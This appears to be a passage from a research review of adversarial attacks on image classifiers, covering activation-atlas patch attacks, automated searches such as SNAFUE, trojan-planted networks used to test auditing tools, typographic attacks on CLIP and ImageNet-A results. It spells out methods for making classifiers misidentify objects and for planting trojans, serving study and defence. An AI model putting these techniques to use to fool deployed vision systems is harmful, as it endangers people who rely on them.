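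There are two ways to choose which vectors to keep. The stricter way keeps a vector only if it supports the class more than any other. The looser way keeps any vector that strongly supports the class, even if it supports another class more. Fish, for example, are good evidence for "snorkel" but may be better evidence for some kind of fish.

The attacks below depend on the more permissive filter because they use features that mainly support some unrelated class. The stricter filter would have removed those features.

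To compare two classes, the group set each icon's horizontal position by the difference between its attributions to the two classes, and used t-SNE to place similar icons at similar heights. Icons near the left or right edge support one class more strongly, while those in the middle support both about equally. An attacker who wants to change the classifier's answer from one class to the other can look along the target class's edge for an icon that seems out of place.

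### Three attacks planned by hand

The comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver" showed clear tubes and bird-like creatures on the snorkel side. The scuba side showed shark-like creatures and an icon of something round, shiny and metallic, which also strongly supported the label "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues guessed that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. They pasted a picture resembling that icon into a photograph labelled "snorkel", and the classification changed to "scuba diver".

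The second attack came from comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark". The shark side showed the expected water and fins, but also an icon that looked like a baseball. Its attributions included many kinds of ball, with "baseball" ranked first. The group's explanation is that one detector responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark", and pasting in a larger one changed it to "baseball".

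The size of the patch can change which label the classifier chooses, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the photograph alone gives "grey whale" a score of 10, "great white shark" 8 and "baseball" 0, and each unit of patch size adds 3 to the shark's score and 6 to the baseball's. The highest score then goes to "great white shark" at size 1 and to "baseball" at size 3.

| Patch size | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball | Answer |
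|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | Grey whale |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 6 | Great white shark |
| 3 | 10 | 17 | 18 | Baseball |

The patch supports "baseball" twice as strongly as "great white shark", but the rest of the photograph, with its water and large grey animal, already brings the shark's score close to the whale's. A small patch is therefore enough to make "great white shark" the top class, though the score for "baseball" catches up as the patch grows.

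Only the middle row shows a clear mistake, because "great white shark" is wrong whichever object people name. "Baseball" is a defensible answer for a photograph of a whale and a large baseball. By Song and colleagues' definition, the altered photograph is an unrestricted adversarial example as long as people still call it a whale and find it realistic enough to label. It would fail Fazlija and colleagues' test because the baseball is obviously pasted in.

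For the third attack, the group compared "frying pan" with "wok" and found icons on the wok side that resembled noodles and strongly supported "carbonara". Adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan could change the answer to "wok", but this patch lowered the original class's score less than the other patches did. The noodle icons' position nearer the middle of the comparison had suggested this weaker effect.

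### Multi-use features and misleading context

Carter and colleagues call the locomotive and baseball detectors *multi-use features*, meaning that they respond to very different things that look alike. Olah and colleagues had already described single neurons in the same network that respond to a mixture of ideas, such as cats and cars, and called them "poly-semantic". A multi-use feature in an atlas instead combines many neurons, and the things it responds to look alike.

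The noodles expose a different weakness, because the network may recognise them correctly and still be wrong to treat them as evidence about the pan. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* suggests that the training set had more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. Counting the images would test this. The article calls this the more interesting case because the network relies on something that correlates with the right answer but doesn't cause it, and compares it to errors that lead to unfair or biased decisions.

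The distinction affects how the network could be repaired. More photographs of noodles in frying pans would probably weaken the association with woks. It is less clear which photographs would teach the network to separate stitching from teeth. Baseballs rarely appear next to whales, and other evidence in an ordinary photograph, such as grass or open sea, is normally enough to tell the objects apart, so training rarely penalizes the network for confusing stitching with teeth. An attacker can exploit the confusion by putting a baseball and a whale in the same image.

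### Testing the patches

To check that the example photographs weren't just lucky choices, the group chose ten patches for each of the three attacks, including the one from the example, and pasted them into 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the original class. The patches made the classifier choose the intended wrong class in about two in five images. When the group also chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size, the rate rose to about one in two.

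That rise is small, which suggests that the exact placement matters less than what the patch shows. But some patches worked much better than others. The overall success rate was about one in two, while OpenAI gives a rate of 45% for noodles and up to 93% for some of the attacks on multi-use features.

A patch might change the classifier's answer just by hiding the whale's head. The group therefore compared each patch with a square of random noise, which would hide just as much. This is a sensible control for missing evidence, but it does not show that the stitching matters, because pasting in almost any real object might change the answer when noise would not. A plain white ball or a baseball with its stitching painted out would test the stitching explanation more directly.

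Adversarial patches, small stickers whose pixels a program optimises to force a chosen answer, work far more reliably than the atlas attacks, as Carter and colleagues admit. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) compares earlier attacks and counts the atlas attacks as targeted but not as universal, usable on physical objects or transferable to other networks. They are interesting because people designed them from a description of the network's mistake, whereas an optimised patch can fool a classifier without anyone learning which things the classifier has confused.

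### How far the tests support the reading of an icon

An atlas suggests a hypothesis, such as "this network treats red stitching as evidence for a shark", and pasting a baseball into an image tests it. The test is necessary because someone has to interpret the icon, deciding that a red and white curve is stitching and that the same detector responds to teeth. A successful patch is better evidence for the stitching interpretation than for the teeth one, because it shows that baseballs push the network towards "great white shark" but not what in a shark photograph normally activates the detector.

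It is also hard to tell how often reading an atlas leads to a working attack, because the three comparisons are selected successes. Carter and colleagues say that not all comparisons reveal such patches and that some icons have no effect when turned into patches. The figure of two in five describes how well patches work once someone has found a promising comparison. To measure the method itself, researchers would have to write down predictions for a random set of comparisons before testing any, and report the failures too. Carter and colleagues also note that another approach would probably be better for finding patches systematically.

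A later experiment gives reason for caution about synthesised images in general. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes a survey in which 1,000 people used such images to try to identify flaws that researchers had planted in a network. Each question had eight possible answers, and no single tool led people to the right one more than half the time on average. Images of inner neurons were among the less useful. The survey did not include atlases. One suggested reason for the poor result is that networks usually recognise a feature through several neurons together, which is an argument in favour of atlases.

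### Features the map can miss

#### Sampling

An atlas can show only the features that appear in its sample, which includes just one position from each photograph. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were often enough, which may be true for common features. But a feature that occurs in one vector in 100,000 would appear about once in a sample of that size, and about ten times in a sample of a million.

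An atlas also depends on which images are sampled. The group used training photographs because they wanted to know what the network had learned to recognise. An attacker can submit recoloured or generated pictures that produce activations unlike any in the sample, and an atlas made from ordinary photographs would not show those activations.

#### Averaging

Suppose a cell holds 95 vectors for fur, each (1, 0), and five for stitching, each (0, 1). Their average is (0.95, 0.05), about 3° from pure fur, so the icon will show fur but no stitching. A finer grid might separate them, but the choice of grid is somewhat arbitrary, and the group warns that a poor choice can hide important features.

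Averaging can also produce a combination of features that no photograph contained. If half the vectors in a cell are (2, 0) and half are (0, 2), their average is (1, 1), and the icon will show both features together. A reader could easily mistake the pair for one multi-use feature.

#### The flat layout

UMAP and t-SNE reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, and the resulting layout can change greatly with their settings. In the mixed4c atlas, one can trace a path from water through beaches to rocky cliffs, or from a single person to a crowd. Carter and colleagues drew these paths on the two-dimensional layout and do not know what they correspond to in the original space.

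"Activation Atlas" also tried grouping the vectors with clustering methods such as k-means, which do not depend on a flat layout, but rejected them because the icons looked worse and were harder to interpret. That is reasonable for a tool people have to read, but it favours an arrangement that looks meaningful over one that may describe the activations more accurately.

Similar features end up in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers, which makes the atlases hard to compare. The same problem arises with atlases of two slightly different networks, so a developer could not simply make one atlas before a repair and another after it and look for the difference.

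#### New combinations

A few hundred neurons can activate in an enormous number of combinations, and an atlas shows only those that occurred in its sample. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for attacks, because attacks often rely on combinations that training photographs lack.

The atlas also doesn't show which things appear together in a photograph, because each activation vector describes only one position. In the example of the whale and the baseball, the vectors for the sea and the ball may both be ordinary, and only their combination is new. No cell in the atlas represents that combination, so the researchers had to think of it themselves.

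#### One network

The group tested its patches only on InceptionV1, which may have been a favourable choice. Olah and colleagues had used the same network, also called GoogLeNet, because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful.

The three weaknesses are not unique to that network, however. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, used an automated search to find working patches for the same three pairs of classes on a ResNet-18. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, so its photographs may partly explain the shared weaknesses. Fortune (2021) reported that OpenAI researchers also examined the neurons of CLIP, a newer kind of model that links images with text, and found a bias involving written words and symbols that someone could use to fool it.

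Activation atlases have worked less consistently on other models. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Computational Pathology*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) made atlases for a vision transformer that classifies microscope images of tissue. Four pathologists independently labelled the icons. The table shows their agreement as Fleiss' κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Adenocarcinomas are cancers that arise in glandular tissue.

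| Labels to choose from | Agreement between pathologists (κ) |
|---|---|
| Nine types of tissue | 0.58 |
| Five cancers, with adenocarcinomas merged | 0.82 |
| Five cancers, each separate | 0.59 |
| Eleven cancers, with adenocarcinomas merged | 0.37 |
| Eleven cancers, each separate | 0.11 |

The pathologists agreed fairly consistently on the broad categories but only slightly better than chance on the finest ones. They also disagreed more about real images when the categories were finer, so Gustav and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the difficulty of the diagnoses. Gustav and colleagues call the atlases exploratory summaries, not causal explanations. Results also depended on the layer. They chose the fourteenth of 24 because earlier layers showed mostly simple patterns and later ones broke up into specialised fragments.

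## Automated searches for features that mislead a classifier

A person using an activation atlas has to interpret its icons and think of an attack. Between 2021 and 2023, Stephen Casper of MIT and several co-authors wrote programs that automated more and more of this work, then tested how much such programs help people find a network's flaws.

### Optimising a visible feature

An ordinary adversarial patch can fool a classifier and still look like coloured noise, which tells nobody what the classifier has confused. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper's group drew the patch with BigGAN, an image generator, and adjusted the numbers inside the generator instead of the pixels. The patch then tends to contain things with recognisable shapes. With P for the patch and y_t for the wrong label that the attacker wants, the program minimises

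$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{CE}(f(x\oplus P),y_t)\right]+\lambda_1\mathrm{TV}(P)+\lambda_2R(P)+\lambda_3H(P)-\lambda_4\,\mathrm{CE}(f'(P),y_t).$$

The expectation is an average over many photographs x, with the patch pasted (⊕) at random positions and randomly blurred, rotated and recoloured. It is small when the target classifier f gives the wrong label a high score. The other terms shape the patch itself:

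- TV penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages noise.
- R is small when a GAN discriminator takes the patch for a real image.
- H is small when a second classifier, f′, is sure that the patch shows one particular class.
- The last term rewards a patch that f′ does *not* label as y_t.

The last three terms are meant to make the patch look like something other than the target class, but they only partly work. One patch that made the network output "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane, but it also had some of a pufferfish's colouring and pattern. When the patch is shrunk to a sixteenth of a photograph, the crane may be harder to make out than the pattern.

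The patches also worked when printed. The group made 100, printed the ten best and photographed each next to nine everyday objects. The network's average confidence in the wrong label was 31%. In a separate digital test, pasting in a real picture of the target class gave an average of 0.24%. Even if the 90 unprinted patches had no effect, the average across all 100 would be about 3%, more than ten times the 0.24% from real pictures.

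A picture of something else works much better than a picture of the target, which is a little suspicious. The generator could have added a texture that affects the network but means nothing to a viewer, so the visible object may not be the cause.

### Testing the features with natural objects

To rule this out, the group looked at the patches, guessed which feature was responsible and pasted in an ordinary photograph of an object with that feature. They left out the disguise terms for these tests. Patches that made the network label bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network treats a bee with coloured balls as a fly. When the researchers pasted a traffic light, which also has coloured circles, into a photograph of a bee, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

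Nobody had optimised the traffic light's pixels against the network, so this result is much better evidence for the guess than the synthetic patch. It shows the confusion exists but not how common it is. For most attacks, the group tried up to ten natural objects, and the published examples are the six photographs out of 50 in which the target's confidence rose most.

The search also covers combinations that an atlas leaves out, such as a whale with a baseball. Casper's program optimises the patch inside photographs of the original class, so it looks for features that mislead the network in that setting. When the group instead synthesised images only to raise the score for "fly", they found little sign of traffic lights.

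The group fine-tuned the network to choose between two similar classes, using images with and without the adversarial features. This raised accuracy by an average of 42 percentage points across five pairs of classes. Carter and colleagues had attacked three of these pairs with their atlas, and accuracy rose by 39 points for sharks and whales, 47 for frying pans and woks, and 49 for scuba divers and snorkels. But choosing between two classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, and it is unclear from these figures whether a new search would find other features that fool the retrained network.

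### Automating the copy and paste

A person still had to recognise the circles and think of a traffic light. Casper and colleagues replaced that step with SNAFUE, short for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings". For a given pair of classes, it works as follows:

1. Make 30 synthetic patches as before and keep the ten most effective.
2. Pass these patches and about a quarter of a million natural images through the target classifier, and record the activations of its second-to-last layer.
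3. Find the 300 natural images whose activations point in the direction most similar to those of any synthetic patch. Skip any image for which the classifier ranks the target class among its top ten answers.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the original class and keep the ten that most raise the target's confidence.

Before the comparison in step 3, the program gives less weight to neurons whose activations vary a lot among the synthetic patches. Each neuron's weight is 1 minus the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean, or zero if that is negative. A neuron with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3 is ignored. The remaining neurons respond similarly to all the successful patches, so they are more likely to matter to the attack.

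SNAFUE found working patches for all nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet that the group knew of. They then ran SNAFUE on a ResNet-18 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, targeting the five classes that the network most often confused with that class. The patches covered about 15% of each photograph.

| Patches | Number tested | Worked on at least half of the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images chosen by SNAFUE | 50,000 | 6.9% |
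| The best one for each pair of classes | 5,000 | 19.3% |
| Control: pieces of real pictures of the target class | not given | 10.4% |
| SNAFUE, from items of clothing to traffic objects | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The control did better than SNAFUE, which is roughly what one should expect. Pasting part of a carton into a photograph of an envelope makes "carton" a reasonable label. SNAFUE is supposed to find patches that don't make the wrong label reasonable, and its patches worked about two thirds as often as the control's.

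It is uncertain how many of the patches really give no such reason, because the only check, step 3, relies on the classifier under attack. In one case, the program made the network label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants by pasting in pictures of African elephants, which had passed the filter. The network had confused two kinds of elephant, which is hardly an adversarial example. Asking people to label the patches would have shown how often this happened.

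Cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. The network probably learned these associations from its training photographs, since cats often sit in boxes. Black and white birds made it label photographs of another class as "killer whale", and red or orange cars made it choose "fiddler crab". Casper and colleagues attribute the bird and car results to the network representing different things in the same way, which is close to what Carter and colleagues called a multi-use feature.

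The last row of the table shows a serious limitation of the method. The group chose clothing and traffic objects to simulate a car failing to see a pedestrian, and only one natural patch in 1,000 worked reliably. Just over half of the patches fooled the network on at least one photograph, so an attacker who needs a single error could still use the method. A developer looking for general weaknesses would learn much less from it.

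SNAFUE can't find a feature missing from its collection of images. It may also miss one that is present, because the synthetic patches for a pair of classes tend to resemble one another. Starting from four patches worked about as well as starting from 64. Someone still has to identify what the ten chosen images have in common. A captioning model and ChatGPT, tested on this task, correctly identified cats and children but found no common theme in a set of images with parallel bars.

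### A test with planted flaws

Plausible explanations of these examples, such as those about coloured circles or cats, are hard to verify because nobody knows what the network has learned. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* avoids this problem by planting known flaws. It fine-tunes a ResNet-50 on altered training data so that the network learns twelve trojans, each of which links a trigger to a randomly chosen wrong class.

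| Type of trojan | What the group changed | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasted a small picture into 1 image in 3,000 and changed its label | Smiley face, "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style | Gave 1 image in 3,000 a new texture and changed its label | Elephant skin, "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Natural object | Changed the label of about 1 in 1,500 images, choosing ones that contained the object | Fork, "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

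Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any photograph. The rest worked only on photographs of one class, to imitate errors that depend on a combination of features. For instance, a green star made the network classify wallets as orangutans. The network lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

The group first tried 16 tools that, like Grad-CAM, highlight the parts of an image responsible for a classifier's answer. They gave each tool an image that already contained a patch trigger, and the task was only to mark where the trigger was. Most did little better, if at all, than a simple edge detector. This is another reason to doubt that an attacker or a developer can rely on such tools to find what influences a network's answer.

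The main test compared nine tools that synthesise or search for images without seeing the trigger. For each trojan, 100 people looked at ten images from one tool and picked the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The best tools were both versions of the feature-level adversaries, SNAFUE, and one method of synthesising an image that activates the output neuron for the target class, but people scored no higher than 50% with any of them. TABOR, a method designed to reconstruct trojan triggers, was among the worst. People scored highest when they saw all the tools' images together, though the margin was not statistically significant. No tool helped people identify the style trojans, which is a notable gap because changing the texture of a whole image is also one way to make an unrestricted adversarial example.

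Real audits are probably harder than this test, because trojans tend to be unusually strong associations and an auditor does not have a list of eight options that includes the answer. SNAFUE's collection of natural images also included the four patch triggers, so the method could return the answer itself. Its good result on natural objects is therefore probably stronger evidence than a good result on patches.

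### Written words that fool CLIP

People can also find attacks by inspecting neurons directly, as Goh (2021) did in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* with CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model. CLIP has no fixed list of classes. To use it as a classifier, the user supplies possible labels as text, and CLIP picks the label whose vector is closest to the image's. Some of its neurons respond to a subject, such as a particular public figure or fictional character, rather than to a shape or texture.

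Many of these neurons also respond to pictures of writing. OpenAI explains that one "finance" neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". When the researchers put dollar signs on a picture of a dog, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank. Handwriting can also fool CLIP. The Decoder describes an apple with a note reading "iPod" that CLIP classified as an iPod, and a dog that it classified as a pizza because of the word "pizza".

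These typographic attacks require a pen but no access to the model. They are unrestricted adversarial examples by Song and colleagues' definition, provided that people still call the object an apple. One could argue that CLIP only read the label on the apple. That argument is weaker for the dollar signs, because the picture contained neither a piggy bank nor the words "piggy bank", and the signs are related to the bank only in meaning.

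OpenAI attributed the weakness to CLIP's training on images and text together, so InceptionV1 or a ResNet trained only on labelled photographs should be less vulnerable. The researchers studied one fairly small version of CLIP, and larger versions might behave differently.

### Recent evidence on neurons with several meanings

The finance neuron responded only to things related to money, but an attacker could still use it. This matters for a debate that began in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers were wrong to think neurons commonly mix unrelated things. Researchers usually explain such mixtures by superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated features in the same ones.

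Cammarata's essay starts with InceptionV1, the image classifier behind the activation atlases. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. After modern changes to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, Cammarata judged 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions did not combine unrelated things either. For example, smaller versions had one neuron for cars in general, while larger ones had several for different kinds of car.

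Cammarata also has a new explanation for the network's best-known mixed neuron, which responds to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), it detects a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron detects a single feature, but a picture of a car could still add to the evidence for a cat. A neuron can therefore be understandable and still contribute to a wrong classification, and understanding it makes an attack easier to plan.

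The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and its figures depend on what one counts as a single job. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's objection applies less to InceptionV1, which is tiny compared with those models.

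The language-model evidence bears on image classifiers only indirectly. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, they measured what a neuron adds to the model's output, and an attacker cares at least as much about what makes it fire. One of their neurons has a single output, the name "John", but two unrelated triggers, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. An image classifier with a neuron like that could confuse a baseball with a shark and still do well on their measure.

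Even if every neuron is readable, a decision may involve too many of them to follow. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer of a language model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 language models. For each token (a word or piece of a word), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Image classifiers may not follow the same pattern, but this result is a reason not to extrapolate from InceptionV1 to much larger vision models.

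Neurons have become more useful for finding planted flaws. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned language model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Images of inner neurons had been of little use in the trojan survey, but participants saw only synthesised pictures from the altered network. Someone auditing an image classifier could also compare its neurons before and after fine-tuning if they had a copy of the earlier network.

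## Naturally occurring failures and tests of deployed systems

An attacker can find a classifier's flaws by collecting ordinary photographs and keeping the ones it misclassifies, as in Gilmer and colleagues' test set attack. The attacker does not need to inspect the classifier's neurons or alter any image. A photograph found this way is adversarial only because someone selected it for its effect on the classifier, so the broader definitions of an unrestricted adversarial example include it, but Fazlija and colleagues' definition does not.

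### How Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 such photographs into a test set called ImageNet-A. They used only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that any error would be a bad one. Confusing two breeds of terrier is forgivable, but mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is not. For each class, they worked as follows:

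1. Download photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, relying on the labels and tags that users had given them.
2. Run two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each photograph. Discard the photograph if they get any crop right, or if either gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
3. Keep at most 15 photographs of each confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx, so that a few common mistakes do not dominate the set.
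4. Select clear, good-quality photographs by hand, each showing only one of the classes.

For dragonflies, the group started with 81,413 photographs. The classifiers' filter left 8,925 (about 11%), and the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452. The group picked 80 of those, although hundreds more would have qualified. Manual selection matters because some of the photographs that passed the classifiers' filter may have had wrong labels or shown the insect poorly. Graduate students who had memorised the class list selected the images over several months, and the group estimates that its students label about 90% of the final images correctly.

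Many of the errors resemble those that Carter and colleagues found with activation atlases. The classifiers associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They also mistook thin radiating lines for a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. A classifier labelled different pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. The researchers also corrected an error by changing the colours of a photograph that a network had labelled a banana with high confidence, whereas a colour attack changes colours to cause an error.

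### Scores in 2019 and now

Ordinary classifiers usually correctly label at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs from these 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%. Heavier data augmentation, which alters or mixes the training images, raised this to at most 7.3%. Pre-training on about ten times as many labelled images raised it to 11.4%. The best model Hendrycks and colleagues tested, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, scored 28.2%.

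Newer models have surpassed these scores and the 90% estimate for people. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% for its largest model, and *MoE-ViE* (2026) reports 93.2%, which appears to be the highest published score. Both models were trained on images paired with text and classify images the way CLIP does.

| Model | Training images | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 1.8% |
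| ResNet-50, newly trained | ImageNet | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 6.1% |
| DeiT-base | ImageNet | 28.2% |
| SigLIP2, small version | 10 billion | 55.0% |
| SigLIP2, largest version | 10 billion | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 5.4 billion | 92.6% |
| MoE-ViE, largest version | 3.5 billion | 93.2% |

More data can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP2's small and large versions were trained on the same amount of data and differ by 35 points, though the large one also uses higher-resolution images. Some ImageNet-A photographs, which have been public for years, may also have been among the billions of training images.

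The largest MoE-ViE model scores 85.1% on the ordinary ImageNet test, so ImageNet-A, the adversarial set, now looks like the easier one. The main reason is probably the choice of classes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) found that classes with overlapping meanings caused up to 8.5% of errors on ImageNet but less than 0.8% on ImageNet-A. Of the 962 older models examined in that paper, 801 got less than 30% of ImageNet-A right.

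### Choosing test images by one model's errors

A test set made only of photographs that one classifier got wrong partly measures how much other models' mistakes differ from that classifier's. Suppose classifiers A, B and C each mislabel 100 of the same 1,000 photographs, and B shares 60 of its errors with A while C shares 20. All three are 90% accurate on the full set. On the 100 photographs that A got wrong, A scores 0%, B scores 40% and C scores 80%.

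In ImageNet-A, the classifier A used for filtering is ResNet-50. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) plots each model's ImageNet-A score against its ordinary accuracy and finds a sharp bend at ResNet-50's accuracy, which it attributes mostly to the filtering. There is some sign of this in the table above, where AlexNet scores within half a point of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A despite being much less accurate on normal photographs.

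Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem in language tasks by filtering the same test sets with each of 18 models. Filtering with a stronger model made the test harder for nearly every model. On one task, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering and none scored above 45% afterwards. But the ranking of the models depended on the filter, and a model did especially badly when the filter was built on the same pre-trained network. The filtered sets also contained more examples on which human annotators disagreed.

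The last of these problems should be smaller for ImageNet-A, because people checked every image. DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, which were not used in the filtering, also scored about 2%, which is good evidence that the images don't fool only ResNet-50. ImageNet-A revealed weaknesses that classifiers of its time shared, but it is a poor guide to which of them was the most robust.

The set has a different limitation for current models, because nobody chose its images to fool them. An attacker would repeat the filtering with the current model. Even without new photographs, the attacker would have about 510 of the 7,500 images to use, since the best model's accuracy is 93.2%.

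### An audit of vision-language models

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, audited 22 publicly released models in April 2026. These included versions of CLIP, SigLIP2 and BLIP2, which connects an image network to a language model. Six were "robust CLIP" models, which are copies of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on norm-bounded attacks. The audit ran the models on three kinds of difficult image:

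- ImageNet-A.
- Pictures with misleading words, the weakness that Goh described in CLIP. Some had wrong class names added digitally. Another 1,000, from a set called RTA-100, were photographs of real objects with printed or handwritten labels attached.
- "Language-induced" pictures of ten kinds of animal, which an image generator drew from prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day".

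A genetic algorithm wrote the prompts. It started with 20 prompts for each animal and recombined them over eight generations, favouring those whose pictures fooled a target classifier while still resembling the animal. It searched over descriptions, much as the Adversarial Scenario Attack searches over editing instructions. The prompts the group used had attack success rates above 84%.

CLIP labelled 38.25% of the language-induced pictures correctly. Robust CLIP scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, and was less robust than standard CLIP in most of the tests. SigLIP2 did best in almost all the tests. BLIP2 was not included in the classification test. Added words hardly affected its ability to outline objects, but its outlines were poor anyway.

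The 38.25% figure needs some caution. The pictures went through the same kind of selection as ImageNet-A, and Jia and colleagues do not name the target classifier that guided it. If that classifier was a version of CLIP, CLIP would be at a disadvantage in the comparison with SigLIP2. They also used CLIP's similarity score, rather than human judgment, to check that each picture still resembled the right animal. The ImageNet-A and RTA-100 results do not have this problem because people labelled the photographs in those datasets.

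The group also looked for the cause of the errors inside the networks. When an image contained misleading words, certain attention heads in CLIP (the units that determine which parts of an image to combine) responded strongly to the text, and heat maps shifted from the object to the writing. Weakening those heads might reduce these errors. The group found no consistent pattern for ImageNet-A or the language-induced pictures, so there is no obvious part to repair.

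### Does norm-bounded training make natural failures worse?

The audit's most surprising result is for robust CLIP. It suggests that defending against one kind of adversarial example can increase errors on another, though the result may partly have a simpler cause. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) reports the accuracy of CLIP and the audit's two types of robust CLIP, TeCoA and FARE, on ordinary images and under a norm-bounded attack with a limit of 2/255.

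| Model | ImageNet, no attack | 14 other datasets, no attack | ImageNet, attacked | 14 other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 80.0% | 61.6% | 61.7% | 43.3% |
| FARE | 73.0% | 65.5% | 43.6% | 43.0% |

The robust models became much more accurate under attack and roughly kept or improved their ordinary ImageNet accuracy, but they lost 8 to 12 points on the 14 other datasets even without an attack. Fine-tuning seems to have made them less general than CLIP, which would be expected to hurt them on unusual photographs whether or not the norm limit mattered. Jia and colleagues regard the models as comparable because their ImageNet scores are, but ImageNet is the one dataset where the loss doesn't appear. Fine-tuning CLIP on the same images without any attack and testing it on ImageNet-A could separate the effect of fine-tuning from that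 of the norm limit.

There is also a theoretical reason why the norm limit itself might do harm. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analyse linear regression with *core* features, which determine the answer, and *spurious* ones, which merely accompany it in the training data. A simplified version has one of each. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the core feature x₁ always equals the answer y, and the spurious feature x₂ equals y in nearly all the training data. The most that an attacker with a limit of ε can shift the prediction is

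$$\varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}\ \text{ for } \ell_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\,(|w_1|+|w_2|)\ \text{ for } \ell_\infty.$$

With weights (1, 0), the model uses only the core feature, and the attacker can shift its prediction by ε under either norm. With weights (½, ½), the ℓ2 attacker can shift it by only 0.71ε. Training against ℓ2 attacks therefore favours sharing the weight with the spurious feature, even if this causes a few errors. But when the spurious feature has the wrong sign (x₂ = −y), the weights (½, ½) give 0, while (1, 0) still give y.

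For ℓ∞ attacks, the two choices of weights are equally good, so training does not favour the spurious feature. It does if the spurious feature is larger than the core one. For example, if x₂ is usually 2y, the weights (0, ½) predict y and halve the attacker's effect. Moayeri and colleagues prove more generally that ℓ1 and ℓ2 training increase reliance on spurious features, while ℓ∞ training does so only when those features have the larger scale. Robust CLIP models are trained against ℓ∞ attacks, so the harm could arise in them this way, but the theory does not show that it did.

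Earlier experiments on ImageNet-A suggest that adversarial training has little effect in either direction. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained network scored 1.68%, half a point below the ordinary ResNet-50, but the ordinary network's score was already so low that it could hardly have dropped further. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* found that methods meant to improve robustness barely changed ImageNet-A accuracy. On neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models did about four points better than their ordinary accuracy would predict, though not necessarily better than the same models without the training. The evidence is fairly strong that norm-bounded training doesn't fix natural failures. It plausibly makes them worse for robust CLIP, but this is not yet established as a general rule.

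### Stripes that mislead a vehicle's cameras

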